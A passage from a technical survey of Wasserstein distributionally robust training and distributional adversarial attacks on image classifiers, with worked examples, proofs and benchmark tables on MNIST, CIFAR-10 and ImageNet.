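Duality replaces the search over distributions on the left side with a separate maximisation for each image and a search for one number, γ, on the right. W∞ has no duality result of this kind.

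Half of the proof is short. Take any Q in the ball and the cheapest coupling of P and Q. The average cost is at most ρ, so γ·(ρ − average cost) is never negative, and adding it to the expected loss can't lower it:

E_Q[ℓ(θ; x′, y)] ≤ E[ ℓ(θ; x′, y) − γ·c(x′, x) ] + γρ ≤ E_P[φ_γ(θ; x, y)] + γρ.

The last step holds because φ_γ is the largest value the bracket can take for each image. Every γ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case.

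It takes more work to show that the best of these bounds is exact. For a fixed price, the attacker can send every image to a point within a small tolerance of its best value, using a measurable rule like the one for per-image attacks. This gives

sup over all Q of { E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] − γ·W_c(P, Q) } = E_P[φ_γ(θ; x, y)].

A standard theorem of convex optimization then guarantees a penalty γ at which the two sides of the duality are equal. It applies because the expected loss is linear in Q, W_c is convex in Q, and P lies strictly inside the ball. The loss need only be continuous in the image, so the duality also holds for networks whose loss has many local maxima. For those networks, though, computing φ_γ is as hard as any other search for a worst-case perturbation.

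### When the attacker's problem has one peak

A one-dimensional example shows how the price changes the search. Let the loss be z²/2 and the cost (z − z₀)². The attacker who starts at z₀ maximises

z²/2 − γ(z − z₀)².

The derivative is z − 2γ(z − z₀), and setting it to zero gives

z = 2γz₀/(2γ − 1).

The second derivative is 1 − 2γ. If 2γ exceeds 1, the objective curves downward and this point is its maximum. With γ = 5.5, the attacker multiplies every point by 1.1, and with γ = 1, by 2. If 2γ is below 1, the loss grows faster than the cost, so the attacker always gains by moving farther and no maximum exists. At exactly 2γ = 1, the objective is a straight line, which has no maximum unless z₀ = 0.

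The same comparison of curvatures works for images. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the image differs between any two images by at most L times the distance between them. In any direction, the loss then curves upward by at most L, while subtracting γ‖x′ − x‖² adds a downward curvature of 2γ. If γ > L/2, the attacker's objective is strongly concave, meaning it curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed positive amount, here 2γ − L. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ > L because they allow any cost with a curvature of at least 1, whereas the squared distance used here has a curvature of 2.

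A strongly concave function has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent approaches it at a geometric rate. Ties between perturbations can't occur, so Danskin's theorem gives the true gradient for the network's update. In the earlier example with a single weight w, all perturbations tied at w = 0, and a training step could then raise the worst-case loss. Let the loss there be −w·x′. An attacker who pays for distance moves x to x − w/(2γ), which is a single point for every w, and the surrogate is

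−w·x + w²/(4γ).

With a fixed limit ε on distance, the worst-case loss is −w·x + ε|w|, which has a kink at w = 0. Penalizing distance instead replaces ε|w| with a smooth term.

The condition rules out the most common building block of neural networks, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, t). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0, so no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues also prove, building on work by Katz and colleagues, that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network within fixed limits on each pixel is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They therefore recommend smooth units like the exponential linear unit (ELU), which outputs t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 otherwise. Smoothness makes L finite, but the attacker's problem is guaranteed to be easy only if the penalty on distance is also above L/2.

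### Training and measuring the radius

Training works like PGD training, but without the projection. The search starts at x′ = x and repeats, with step size η,

x′ ← x′ + η·(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x′, y) − 2γ(x′ − x)).

At each ascent step, the loss gradient pushes the image away from its starting point and the distance penalty pulls it back. Sinha and colleagues take 15 steps per image. They prove that, when the penalty weight is above the concavity threshold, their method approaches a stationary point of the average surrogate at the same rate as ordinary training, apart from a fixed error that depends on how accurately the ascent finds the maximum. The stationary point may not be the best network. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training methods.

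Let T_γ(x) be the point that maximises the attacker's objective for the image x. The worst distribution at price γ is then the pushforward of the training sample by T_γ, with probability 1/n on each perturbed image. The defender chooses γ, not the radius, but can measure afterwards how much the attacker spent:

ρ̂ = (1/n)·Σ c(T_γ(xᵢ), xᵢ).

At this radius, the upper bound is exact for the training sample. The average surrogate is, by the definition of T_γ, the average loss at the perturbed images minus γρ̂. The bound adds γρ̂ back, so it equals the average loss at the perturbed images, whose distribution lies inside the ball.

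For example, with the points 0, 1 and 4, the loss z²/2 and γ = 5.5, the attacker moves the points to 0, 1.1 and 4.4. The average squared distance is ρ̂ = (0 + 0.01 + 0.16)/3, or about 0.057. The average loss rises from 2.83 to 3.43, which is the sum of the average surrogate, 3.12, and γρ̂, 0.31. No distribution within an average squared distance of 0.057 from the original points has a higher average loss. The certificate therefore also covers an attacker who may move each point by at most √0.057, or about 0.24, and who can raise the average loss only to 3.26.

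If γ is unchanged, the bound γρ + E_P[φ_γ] remains valid at other radii but is no longer exact. At four times the radius, it gives 4.36, while the true worst case is 4.08. Recomputing the surrogate with a smaller γ can give a tighter bound at that radius.

The certificate is valid only if the ascent finds the true maximum for each image, because stopping early underestimates the surrogate. Since the objective is strongly concave, if its gradient has length g when the ascent stops, the value there is at most g²/(2(2γ − L)) below the maximum. For data outside the sample, the bound requires an extra term for sampling error.

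### Results on small problems

Sinha and colleagues first tried their method on points in the plane, labeled by whether they were more than √2 from the origin. They removed all points near that circle, leaving a wide gap between the classes. About 70% of the remaining points were in the inner class, so most attacks that cross the gap start from the inside, and a robust boundary should lie farther out than an ordinary one. Their method pushed the boundary farther out than ordinary training did, and farther than training with a single-step attack of the same average size. The boundary was nearly circular with ELUs, as it should be for this data, but lopsided with ReLUs. On test points, the certificate was only slightly above the measured worst-case loss near ρ̂.

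They then trained a small convolutional network with ELUs on MNIST, with a distance penalty of about 0.37. The attacker's objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the rest. All the methods they compared had at least 99% accuracy on clean digits. When they set the other methods' ℓ2 budgets to match ρ̂, their network made fewer errors under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD attacks than networks trained with PGD or single-step attacks. The perturbed images that it finally misclassified also tended to look like real digits of another class. For example, one 8 had to change until it resembled a 3.

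The advantage disappears for stronger attacks. When the penalty on distance was halved, the objective stopped being strongly concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods shrank. Compared with networks trained against large ℓ∞ perturbations, Sinha and colleagues' network did better on clean digits and under small attacks but worse under large ones, especially ℓ∞ attacks. They acknowledge that when the attacker is allowed large perturbations, their method becomes "a heuristic just like the other approaches".

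Part of this weakness comes from the choice of transport cost. A squared ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel value that changed most, so subtracting it doesn't add downward curvature in every direction. The convergence guarantee therefore doesn't cover the ℓ∞ attacks that most CIFAR-10 research uses, although Sinha and colleagues give an approximate method for them.

### Is the attacker too weak to matter?

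Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, object that a price high enough to guarantee concavity leaves the attacker unable to do much. At the attacker's best point, the gradient of the loss exactly balances the pull of the price, so

‖x′ − x‖ = ‖∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x′, y)‖ / (2γ).

If γ exceeds L/2, this distance is less than the gradient's length divided by L. For a network with gradients no longer than 10 and an L of 10,000, the attacker would move an image by less than 0.001, far below the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The surrogate is then almost the same as the ordinary loss, so training on it gives almost no protection.

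Nobody can compute L exactly for a large network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that even the simpler problem of bounding how fast the network's output changes is NP-hard, and that known upper bounds for AlexNet reach about a million. However, loose bounds don't show that the true curvature is large. In the MNIST experiment, a distance penalty of 0.37 was enough for 98% of the images, so the loss there curved upward by less than 0.74. Training against the attacker had also flattened the loss around those images. The objection is strongest when someone wants a guarantee for a large network, because that requires a proved value of L, not just low curvature at the images tested.

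Below the threshold, the attacker's objective can have several peaks, and ascent from the original image may climb the wrong one.

### Several candidates for each image

One way to deal with several peaks is to keep more than one candidate perturbation per image. *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2023) does this by describing the attacker's plan as a coupling whose first marginal is the original data. The transport cost is then an average over the coupling, which is easier to work with than a minimum over all couplings.

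Each image has a set of weighted candidates, which move up the gradient of loss minus the distance penalty. At the same time, weight shifts from candidates with below-average payoffs to those with above-average payoffs, keeping each image's total weight fixed. The defender does the reverse with a weighted collection of parameters, which can be the hidden units themselves in a network with one hidden layer. Sinha and colleagues' attacker corresponds to a single candidate per image.

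García Trillos and García Trillos prove that, as the numbers of candidates and parameters grow, both collections behave like continuous distributions that evolve according to a pair of differential equations. Under further conditions, the time averages of these distributions approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The averaged defender is then close to the best possible defence against this attacker.

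The theorem requires the loss to be convex in the network's output, which is true of common losses. It also requires the candidates to start out spread over the entire space of possible images, which is impossible in practice when that space has 3,072 dimensions. Candidates can't make up for a poor start by moving, because the theorem requires their speed to fall so quickly that each one travels only a small total distance. The method therefore relies mainly on adjusting their weights. A second theorem removes the need for this initial spread for the attacker if the penalty on distance is large enough to make the attacker's problem strongly concave, but such a large penalty brings back the original restriction.

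### Matching images with destinations

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues start by relating the attacker's problems for different images. If the original images have the same label, the total loss depends on where the perturbed images end up, but not on which original went to which destination. The transport cost does depend on this matching, so an optimal attacker must choose the matching that minimizes the total transport cost.

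Take any images x₁, …, x_k with destinations x₁′, …, x_k′. The map is cyclically monotone if no reshuffling σ of the destinations lowers the total squared distance:

Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖² ≤ Σ ‖xᵢ − x′_σ(i)‖².

On a line, this means the map never reverses the order of two points. For example, multiplying every point by 1.1 keeps them in order.

The proof that an optimal map has this property takes three lines. Each xᵢ′ is the best destination for xᵢ, so it is at least as good as the destination of any other image:

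ℓ(xᵢ′) − γ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖² ≥ ℓ(x′_σ(i)) − γ‖x′_σ(i) − xᵢ‖².

When we sum over i, the same losses appear on both sides and cancel, leaving the inequality above. The argument works for any loss, however many peaks it has. It also works for a finite sample, whereas Brenier's theorem, a similar result about the optimal transport map between two given distributions, requires the first distribution to have a density.

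The Monge gap measures how much a map T overspends:

M(T) = E_P[‖T(x) − x‖²] − W₂(P, T#P)².

For example, the map that swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 4 alone has an average squared distance of 2/3. The swap doesn't change the distribution, so the optimal plan moves nothing and the Monge gap is 2/3. An attacker who uses T could produce the same distribution with the optimal plan's smaller average squared distance, so T falls short of the attacker's best possible result by at least γ·M(T).

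A weak attack can harm the defender. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, for losses convex in θ, the error of training is at most the usual optimization error plus the attacker's average shortfall. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, so the result is only a guide for them.

On a line, separate gradient ascent for each point preserves the order if the steps are small enough. If two points met, the loss would push both equally, and the distance penalty would pull each back towards its own starting point, restoring their order. This argument fails in the plane. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use a loss with two long ridges, a high one on the left and a lower one on the right, and a penalty of 3 per unit of squared distance. Ascent takes the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) on the low ridge and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00) on the high one, so the points swap sides.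 Exchanging their destinations would lower the average squared distance from about 18.3 to 14.0, so the Monge gap is about 4.3 and the attacker's shortfall is at least about 13.

The true shortfall is much larger than the Monge gap. The loss is about 469 at the high-ridge destination but only 159 at the low-ridge one. If both points went to the high ridge, the attacker's average payoff would rise by about 145. The gap leaves out most of this because it compares only plans that lead to the same final distribution. It is even zero for a map that leaves every image in place, which is useless as an attack.

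### Sharing destinations and learning convex functions

The first remedy that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, multi-start particle ascent, lets images use each other's destinations. For a batch of images, it works as follows:

1. Put the current perturbed images into a common pool.
2. Let each image choose the member of the pool with the highest loss minus price, measuring the distance from its own original.
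3. Take several gradient steps from each chosen point.
4. Repeat for a few rounds, and finish with another round of choosing.

The method may send several images to the same point, as in the two-ridge example, where both points move to the high ridge. The final choice makes the map cyclically monotone on the batch, because giving any image another's destination would not improve its objective. The method can still do worse than separate ascent, because an early choice may move an image away from a better peak near its starting point.

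Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that for any positive penalty on distance, this method comes close to the true worst case if the batch is large enough. The proof relies on the batch containing an image near each image's best destination. For a tolerance δ in m dimensions, the required batch size grows like (1/δ)^(m/2), which for δ = 0.1 and CIFAR-10 is about 10¹⁵³⁶ images, while their experiment used batches of 256.

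Their second remedy is to learn a map that is cyclically monotone by design. A map has this property everywhere exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function, or a subgradient where the function has kinks. For example, x²/2 has the gradient x, which leaves every point in place, and 0.55x² has the gradient 1.1x. An input-convex neural network represents the convex function. Its hidden layers use convex, non-decreasing units, and the weights from one hidden layer to the next are always positive, so each layer remains a convex function of the image. Direct connections from the image to each layer can have weights of either sign.

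In each round of training, the attacker takes several gradient steps on the convex network's parameters to raise the average loss minus the distance penalty, and the defender then updates the classifier on the perturbed images. As in FlowDRO, the attacker must apply the same rule to every image.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a standard network on clean CIFAR-10 images and then continued its training with each method for 50 passes through the data. The methods that charge for distance used a price of 30. All the attacks in this table had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

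| Attacker during training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Monge gap | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | – | – |
| PGD with a fixed limit | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 0.00081 | 659 |
| Separate ascent with a price | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 0.00080 | 1,320 |
| 32 particles per image | 91.03% | 53.28% | 50.37% | 0.00563 | 6,396 |
| Unrestricted learned map | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 0.00325 | 11,051 |
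| Multi-start ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 0.00047 | 3,612 |
| Gradient of a convex network | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 0.0000001 | 4,037 |

Replacing the fixed limit with a penalty on distance didn't help alone, as separate ascent did slightly worse than PGD training. Both new methods improved robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the convex network beat separate ascent by nearly nine points. Its accuracy was almost the same under PGD and AutoAttack, which makes misleading gradients an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

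The convex-network method's gains require extra computation. It took three times as long as separate ascent, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe it as faster than every other DRO baseline.

They also tested the networks on images with corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects. Multi-start ascent averaged 83.2% accuracy and the convex network 82.8%, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training and 79.2% for separate ascent. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of natural photographs with the same classes, ordinary training was still best, at 87.1% against 82.6% for the convex network.

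It is less clear that better matching produced these gains. The two methods with the smallest Monge gaps were the most robust, as the theory suggests, but the particle method had the largest gap and still did better than separate ascent. The gaps are also tiny. Separate ascent had a gap of 0.0008, which with a distance penalty of 30 implies only that the attacker lost at least 0.024 in average payoff.

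Geometry gives another reason for doubt. If all the images in a batch are more than 1 apart in Euclidean length and the attacker moves each by at most 0.5, every destination is closer to its own original than to any other image. Reassigning destinations among the images then can't lower the total transport cost, so ascent on each image separately already gives a cyclically monotone assignment. Most pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs are much farther apart than 1, since a length of 1 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each value by less than five brightness steps. A penalty coefficient of 30 also discourages long moves, because moving an image by 1 incurs a penalty of 30, more than an attacker could normally add to the cross-entropy loss.

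Exchanges between different photographs should therefore be rare in this experiment. Some of the improvement may come from other differences between the methods. Multi-start ascent took 30 gradient steps per image instead of 20 and set the step size differently, while the convex network was limited to one smooth rule for the whole batch.

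## What if the attacker may perturb some images more than others?

When each image can move at most ε, the attacker gains nothing by perturbing an image that is too far from the decision boundary to cross it. If the limit applies only to an average over images, the attacker can leave that image unchanged and move others farther than ε. W₁ limits the average distance, and W₂ limits the root-mean-square distance.

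### Why the balls are nested

Take any plan for moving P onto Q, and let d be the distance that a randomly chosen bit of probability travels. The variance of d, which is E[d²] − (E[d])², can't be negative, so

(E[d])² ≤ E[d²] ≤ (max d)².

If no probability travels farther than ε, the root-mean-square distance is at most ε too, and so is the average. Applying this to the cheapest plans gives

W₁(P, Q) ≤ W₂(P, Q) ≤ W∞(P, Q).

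The W₁ ball of radius ε therefore contains the W₂ ball of the same radius, which contains the W∞ ball.

The three balls are different. Suppose the data are four images that are very far apart, and ε = 1.5. Moving one image by 3 and leaving the rest unchanged gives a root-mean-square distance of √(9/4) = 1.5, so the result is in the W₂ ball but outside the W∞ ball. Moving one image by 6 instead gives an average distance of 1.5 but a root-mean-square distance of 3, so only the W₁ ball contains the result.

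For any classifier and radius, worst-case accuracy under W₁ is therefore at most that under W₂, which is at most that under W∞.

### Four images and one budget

Suppose a classifier correctly labels four images that lie 1, 2, 4 and 9 units from the decision boundary. An image counts as an error once it reaches the boundary, and ε = 1.5.

An attacker with a separate budget for each image can flip only the nearest one, so the error is 25%.

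If the limit is on the average, the attacker can move the four images by a total of 4 × 1.5 = 6 units. Flipping the two nearest images uses 3. The remaining 3 units are not enough to move the third image by 4, so an attacker who uses a map stops at an error of 50%. An attacker who uses a coupling can move three quarters of the third image's probability to the boundary and leave the rest where it is, which raises the error to (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 68.75%.

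Under W₂, the squared distances can add up to at most 4 × 1.5² = 9. Moving the two nearest images uses 1 + 4 = 5. The remaining 4 is enough to move a quarter of the third image's probability mass, since moving all of it would take 16.

| Limit of 1.5 on | Error with a map | Error with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Each distance (W∞) | 25% | 25% |
| Root-mean-square distance (W₂) | 50% | 56.25% |
| Average distance (W₁) | 50% | 68.75% |

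To cause as many errors as possible, the attacker flips the images nearest the decision boundary first. An average budget therefore causes as many errors as some larger per-image budget, apart from one image that may be split. In the example, the map within the W₁ limit flips the same two images as an attacker who may move every image by 2.

How much larger that size is depends on the classifier. Suppose a second classifier has its four images at distances of 1, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 from the boundary. A per-image attack with ε = 1.5 again flips only one, so the two classifiers look equally robust. But under the W₁ limit, the attacker can flip three images for 4.3 units and use the remaining 1.7 to move most of the fourth image's probability mass across the boundary, for an error of 98.6%. The error under the W₁ limit depends on how far each image is from the boundary, not just on how many are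 within ε.

### How fast the worst loss grows

Nobody can measure the distance to the decision boundary exactly for a large network, but the gradient of the loss is easy to compute. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this gradient to find the best way to divide a small perturbation budget among images.

Let g(x) be the size of the loss gradient at an image x. For an ℓ2 budget, this is the gradient's Euclidean length. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Moving the image a small distance d in the best direction then raises the loss by about d·g(x). Under a W₂ limit, the attacker wants to maximise E[d·g] while keeping E[d²] at or below ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

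E[d·g] ≤ √E[d²] · √E[g²] ≤ ε·√E[g²],

and the attacker reaches this bound by making d proportional to g. An image with twice the gradient should move twice as far.

The general result holds for every p above 1, for a loss whose rate of change has an upper limit. Let V(ε) be the largest expected loss over the W_p ball, and choose q so that 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then

V(ε) = V(0) + ε·Υ + o(ε), where Υ = (E_P[g(x)^q])^(1/q),

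and o(ε) stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks. The map

T(x) = x + ε·(g(x)/Υ)^(q−1)·h(x)

produces a pushforward whose expected loss matches V(ε) up to the same kind of error. Here h(x) is the direction of size 1 in which the loss rises fastest. For p = ∞, q equals 1, so the factor with g(x) disappears and every image moves by ε. With an ℓ∞ budget, h(x) is the sign of the gradient, and T is exactly the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

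For example, suppose four images have gradients of size 1, 1, 1 and 5, and ε = 0.1. With a per-image limit, the average loss rises by 0.1 times the average gradient, which is 0.2. With a W₂ limit, Υ = √(28/4) ≈ 2.65. The three images with the smaller gradients move by 0.038 each and the fourth moves by 0.189, which raises the average loss by 0.265. As p approaches 1, nearly all of the allowed perturbation goes to the image with the largest gradient, which may then move so far that its original gradient no longer predicts its loss.

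### An attack that shares its budget

Bai and colleagues turned the formula into an attack with many small steps. At each step, the attack moves every image in the best direction for that image, by an amount that depends on how the image's gradient compares with Υ for the whole test set. If the root-mean-square displacement exceeds the W₂ budget, the attack shrinks all the displacements by the same factor. For example, if the budget is 8/255 and the root-mean-square displacement is 10/255, it multiplies every displacement by 0.8.

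The W₂ distance uses the matching between original and perturbed images that minimizes the mean squared distance. Finding that matching takes a lot of computation, so the attack matches each image with its own perturbed version instead. This can only overstate the W₂ distance, so the attack stays within its limit but may perturb the images less than the limit allows.

The choice of loss matters much more here than in a per-image attack. Raising the loss on an image that the network already gets wrong doesn't lower accuracy. With separate budgets this is harmless, but with a shared budget it takes distance away from images that are still correct. Bai and colleagues start from a loss that AutoAttack uses, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly labelled image it equals

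−(z_y − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the network's output for the correct class and z₁, z₂ and z₃ are its three largest outputs. Their rectified version keeps this formula for correct images and is zero for all others. Its gradient vanishes as soon as an image is wrong, and the attacker stops spending on it.

They ran the attack on defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The figures are average accuracies:

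| Attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, per-image limit | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W₂ attack, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W₂ attack, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W₂ attack, rectified DLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The W₂ ball contains the W∞ ball, so a perfect W₂ attack would leave accuracy no higher than AutoAttack does. In three of the six W₂ results accuracy is higher, so those attacks missed the worst case. Only the rectified loss gave a large drop in accuracy with both norms.

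The drop varied a lot between networks. A 2020 network trained on extra photographs and a 2021 network trained on 100 million generated images have almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack, 65.88% and 66.11%. Under the W₂ attack, their accuracy fell to 50.55% and 59.34%. The two classifiers in the four-image example show the same pattern, although part of the difference here may come from how well the attack works on each network.

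Bai and colleagues also use Υ to estimate robust accuracy without a long attack. Suppose the average loss is 2 higher on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. If an attack raises the overall average loss by 0.3, it can't have turned many more than 15% of the images from right to wrong. Replacing the 0.3 with ε·Υ gives an estimate in about a second for 100 images, whereas AutoAttack takes 3 to 40 minutes.

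They derive this as a lower bound on accuracy for small budgets, but assume that no permitted attack shifts the distribution of correctly classified images by an amount comparable to ε. No test sample satisfies this assumption, because an attacker can move many correct images by ε without changing their labels. The approximation also fails at ordinary budgets such as 8/255, where the supposed lower bound exceeded the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks because the loss had grown faster than in the linear formula. The estimate is useful for quick comparisons at small budgets but doesn't certify anything.

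### An earlier attack with a similar name

*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) searched for a worst distribution before Bai and colleagues did, though they believed they were the first to attack networks under a distributional threat model. The 2018 paper states its problem with a W₂ limit, but its algorithm keeps every image within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of its original.

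The attack maximises the expected loss plus a multiple of the KL divergence between the perturbed distribution and a reference distribution that favours low-loss images. It estimates the effect of the divergence by comparing the images in a batch, so each image's step also depends on the positions and gradients of the others. Zheng and colleagues chose this objective partly because it is convex in the distribution, which they say makes the problem easier, but convexity helps when minimising an objective, and their attacker maximises this one.

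One run of the attack, with a budget of 0.3, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to about 90.5%, compared with 92.5% for PGD. Repeated runs from random starting points lowered accuracy further. Fifty runs reduced accuracy to 88.79% on a second MNIST network, which the group had kept secret, and ten runs with a budget of 8/255 reduced it to 44.71% on the group's secret CIFAR-10 network. Both results ranked first in the group's public rankings of attacks at the time.

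When each image has its own perturbation limit, the worst distribution can't do more damage than the worst perturbation of each image separately, so the improvement must have come from a better search within the same limit. AutoAttack, which attacks each image separately, later reached 44.04% on the group's published CIFAR-10 network.

### Looking for the nearest error

When images share a perturbation budget, an attacker benefits from finding the closest point to each image where the network is wrong. Per-image attacks don't need to do this, since any error within ε counts the same. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) therefore split the attack into two stages in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*.

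The first stage looks for a nearby error for each correctly labelled image:

1. Pick the wrong classes with the highest outputs (three of them on CIFAR-10).
2. For each one, take up to 16 steps of size ε/4 in the direction that most increases its output relative to the correct class.
3. When the label changes, repeatedly halve the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one, to get closer to the boundary.
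4. Keep the closest error found.

Each image then has two possible destinations, its original position and the nearby error. The second stage decides how much of the image's probability to send to each. If image i has probability 1/n and its nearest known error is at distance dᵢ, the attacker chooses shares sᵢ between 0 and 1 to maximise

(1/n)·Σ sᵢ, subject to (1/n)·Σ sᵢ·dᵢ^p ≤ ε^p.

This is a linear program, and its solution is the same as in the four-image example. The attacker first flips the images that need the smallest perturbations and splits at most one image. Splitting raised the error by up to 18.75 points in that example, but it can add at most 0.01 points on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Allowing a coupling instead of a map therefore makes a negligible difference in these tests. The method can also use several candidate errors per image, including ones from other attacks.

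The second stage maximises the error rate directly. Le and colleagues proved that ranking classifiers by worst-case loss always agrees with ranking them by robust accuracy only if the loss is essentially the error rate, up to scaling and a constant for each label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition. With ten classes, a network that always gives the right label a probability of 11% and every other label slightly less makes no errors but has a loss of 2.2, while one that always gives the right label 49% and one wrong label 51% is wrong every time but has a loss of 0.71.

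Both stages improve the attack. On a ResNet-18, a small CIFAR-10 network, the W₂ attack of Bai and colleagues reduced accuracy to 46.71%. Le and colleagues took candidate errors from the same attack, added ones from a run with a larger budget, moved them closer to the boundary and chose the shares optimally, which reduced accuracy to 31.42%. Using their own search for candidates reduced it to 25.19%. Candidates from AutoAttack gave 34.96% and took 104 minutes instead of 4. Under a per-image limit, choosing the shares changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points, which agrees with the theory that splitting can't help there.

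These are some of their CIFAR-10 results with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The per-image column shows the strongest attack they ran on each network.

| Network | No attack | Per-image limit | W₂ limit | W₁ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, largest | 93.68% | 73.82% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| 50 million generated images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.84% | 38.32% | 24.87% |
| Yuancheng Xu and colleagues (2023) | 93.69% | 65.84% | 40.76% | 27.69% |
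| Small ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The first network leads RobustBench with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its accuracy falls to 28.53% under a W₁ budget of nominally the same size. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the strongest network's accuracy similarly fell from 60.02% under a per-image limit to 16.41% under W₁. The true worst-case accuracies may be even lower, since the search can miss misclassified images that are closer to the originals.

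### Do standard benchmarks overestimate robustness?

The fall from 73.71% to 28.53% may be misleading, because the attacks behind the two figures move images by very different distances. We can use the results of Le and colleagues to estimate how much the distances differ.

For the leading network, their own search found errors within 8/255 for 17.6% of the test images. Under the W₁ limit, the attack flipped 65.2%, so it had to move nearly half of the test images (47.5%) farther than 8/255. If the attack used its whole budget, it moved these images by 14 to 17 brightness steps on average, about twice the usual limit of 8. The search allows up to 32 steps, an eighth of the range from black to white.

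Some of those images will no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 test images no longer had a clear class after perturbations of at most 8/255. There should be more such images at twice that distance, and under the W₁ result each one counts as an error if the network gives it a new label, even if a person would agree with that label.

The 28.53% is therefore poor evidence against the 73.71%, because RobustBench measures accuracy when no image may move farther than 8/255, while an average budget limits only the mean distance. If a person or a filter might inspect any single image, the attacker has to keep every change small, and the per-image figure applies. An average limit makes more sense when nobody checks individual images, or when the perturbed distribution represents a general shift in the data instead of an attack.

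The distributional results add information about how far images are from the boundary. Yuancheng Xu and colleagues' network has the lowest per-image accuracy of the six large defended networks compared, but the second-highest accuracy under both average limits. Many images must be very close to its boundary, while the rest are comparatively far away. The other five networks rank in the same order under all three limits, so the per-image benchmark gives much the same comparison of them.

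### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) train networks against their earlier W₂ attack. They start with a network that already resists per-image attacks and train it for up to 20 more passes through the data. They use the TRADES objective, except that the attacker trying to change the network's output has a W₂ limit.

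The shared budget is awkward in training, because the right distance for one image depends on the gradients of all the others, and these change after every update. Recomputing them for the whole dataset each time would be too slow. Before each batch, the method estimates Υ from a random tenth of the training images. It then gives the batch a budget of

ε_B = ε·Υ_B/Υ,

where Υ_B is the same quantity for the batch alone. If the gradients in a batch are 20% larger than usual, its budget is 20% larger too. The attack uses the rectified DLR loss, but the network's update uses cross-entropy, because the rectified loss is flat on misclassified images and would give the network no direction in which to correct them.

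Bai and colleagues tried this on five CIFAR-10 networks, using only 40,000 of the original training images. The budget was 8/255, and each entry shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning:

| Original training data | No attack | Per-image PGD | W₂ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 84.92 → 83.71% | 57.05 → 59.99% | 42.99 → 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 86.54 → 85.44% | 60.14 → 62.12% | 43.76 → 53.42% |
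| Extra photographs (2020) | 89.48 → 85.93% | 66.44 → 63.39% | 50.99 → 52.14% |
| 20 million generated images, network A | 92.16 → 88.88% | 70.92 → 68.71% | 53.16 → 58.02% |
| 20 million generated images, network B | 92.44 → 91.45% | 70.62 → 69.19% | 52.14 → 55.93% |

The method works best on the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10. They gained 8 to 10 points under the W₂ attack and 2 to 3 points under PGD, and lost about one point of clean accuracy. The other three became less robust to per-image attacks. The network trained on extra photographs gained 1.15 points under the W₂ attack but lost more than three points in each of the other columns, which is a bad tradeoff for most purposes. Bai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the small original dataset may undo some of the benefit of the larger ones.

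Even the gains under the W₂ attack are uncertain, because the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Le and colleagues later tested the original versions of networks A and B with their closer search and found W₂ accuracies of 35.17% and 34.73%, about 18 points below the figures in the table. An attack that misses so many errors can't reliably show whether fine-tuning moved the boundary away from the images or only made nearby errors harder for that attack to find.

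## What can be proved about a particular trained classifier?

An attack can show that a classifier fails, but it can't show that a classifier is safe. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack in the threat model. Statements about robustness therefore differ in what they rule out:

- An attack result, such as "AutoAttack failed on 73.71% of the test images", gives an upper limit on robust accuracy.
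- A per-image certificate, such as "no change of length up to 0.3 alters the label of this image", rules out every attack on that image within that radius.
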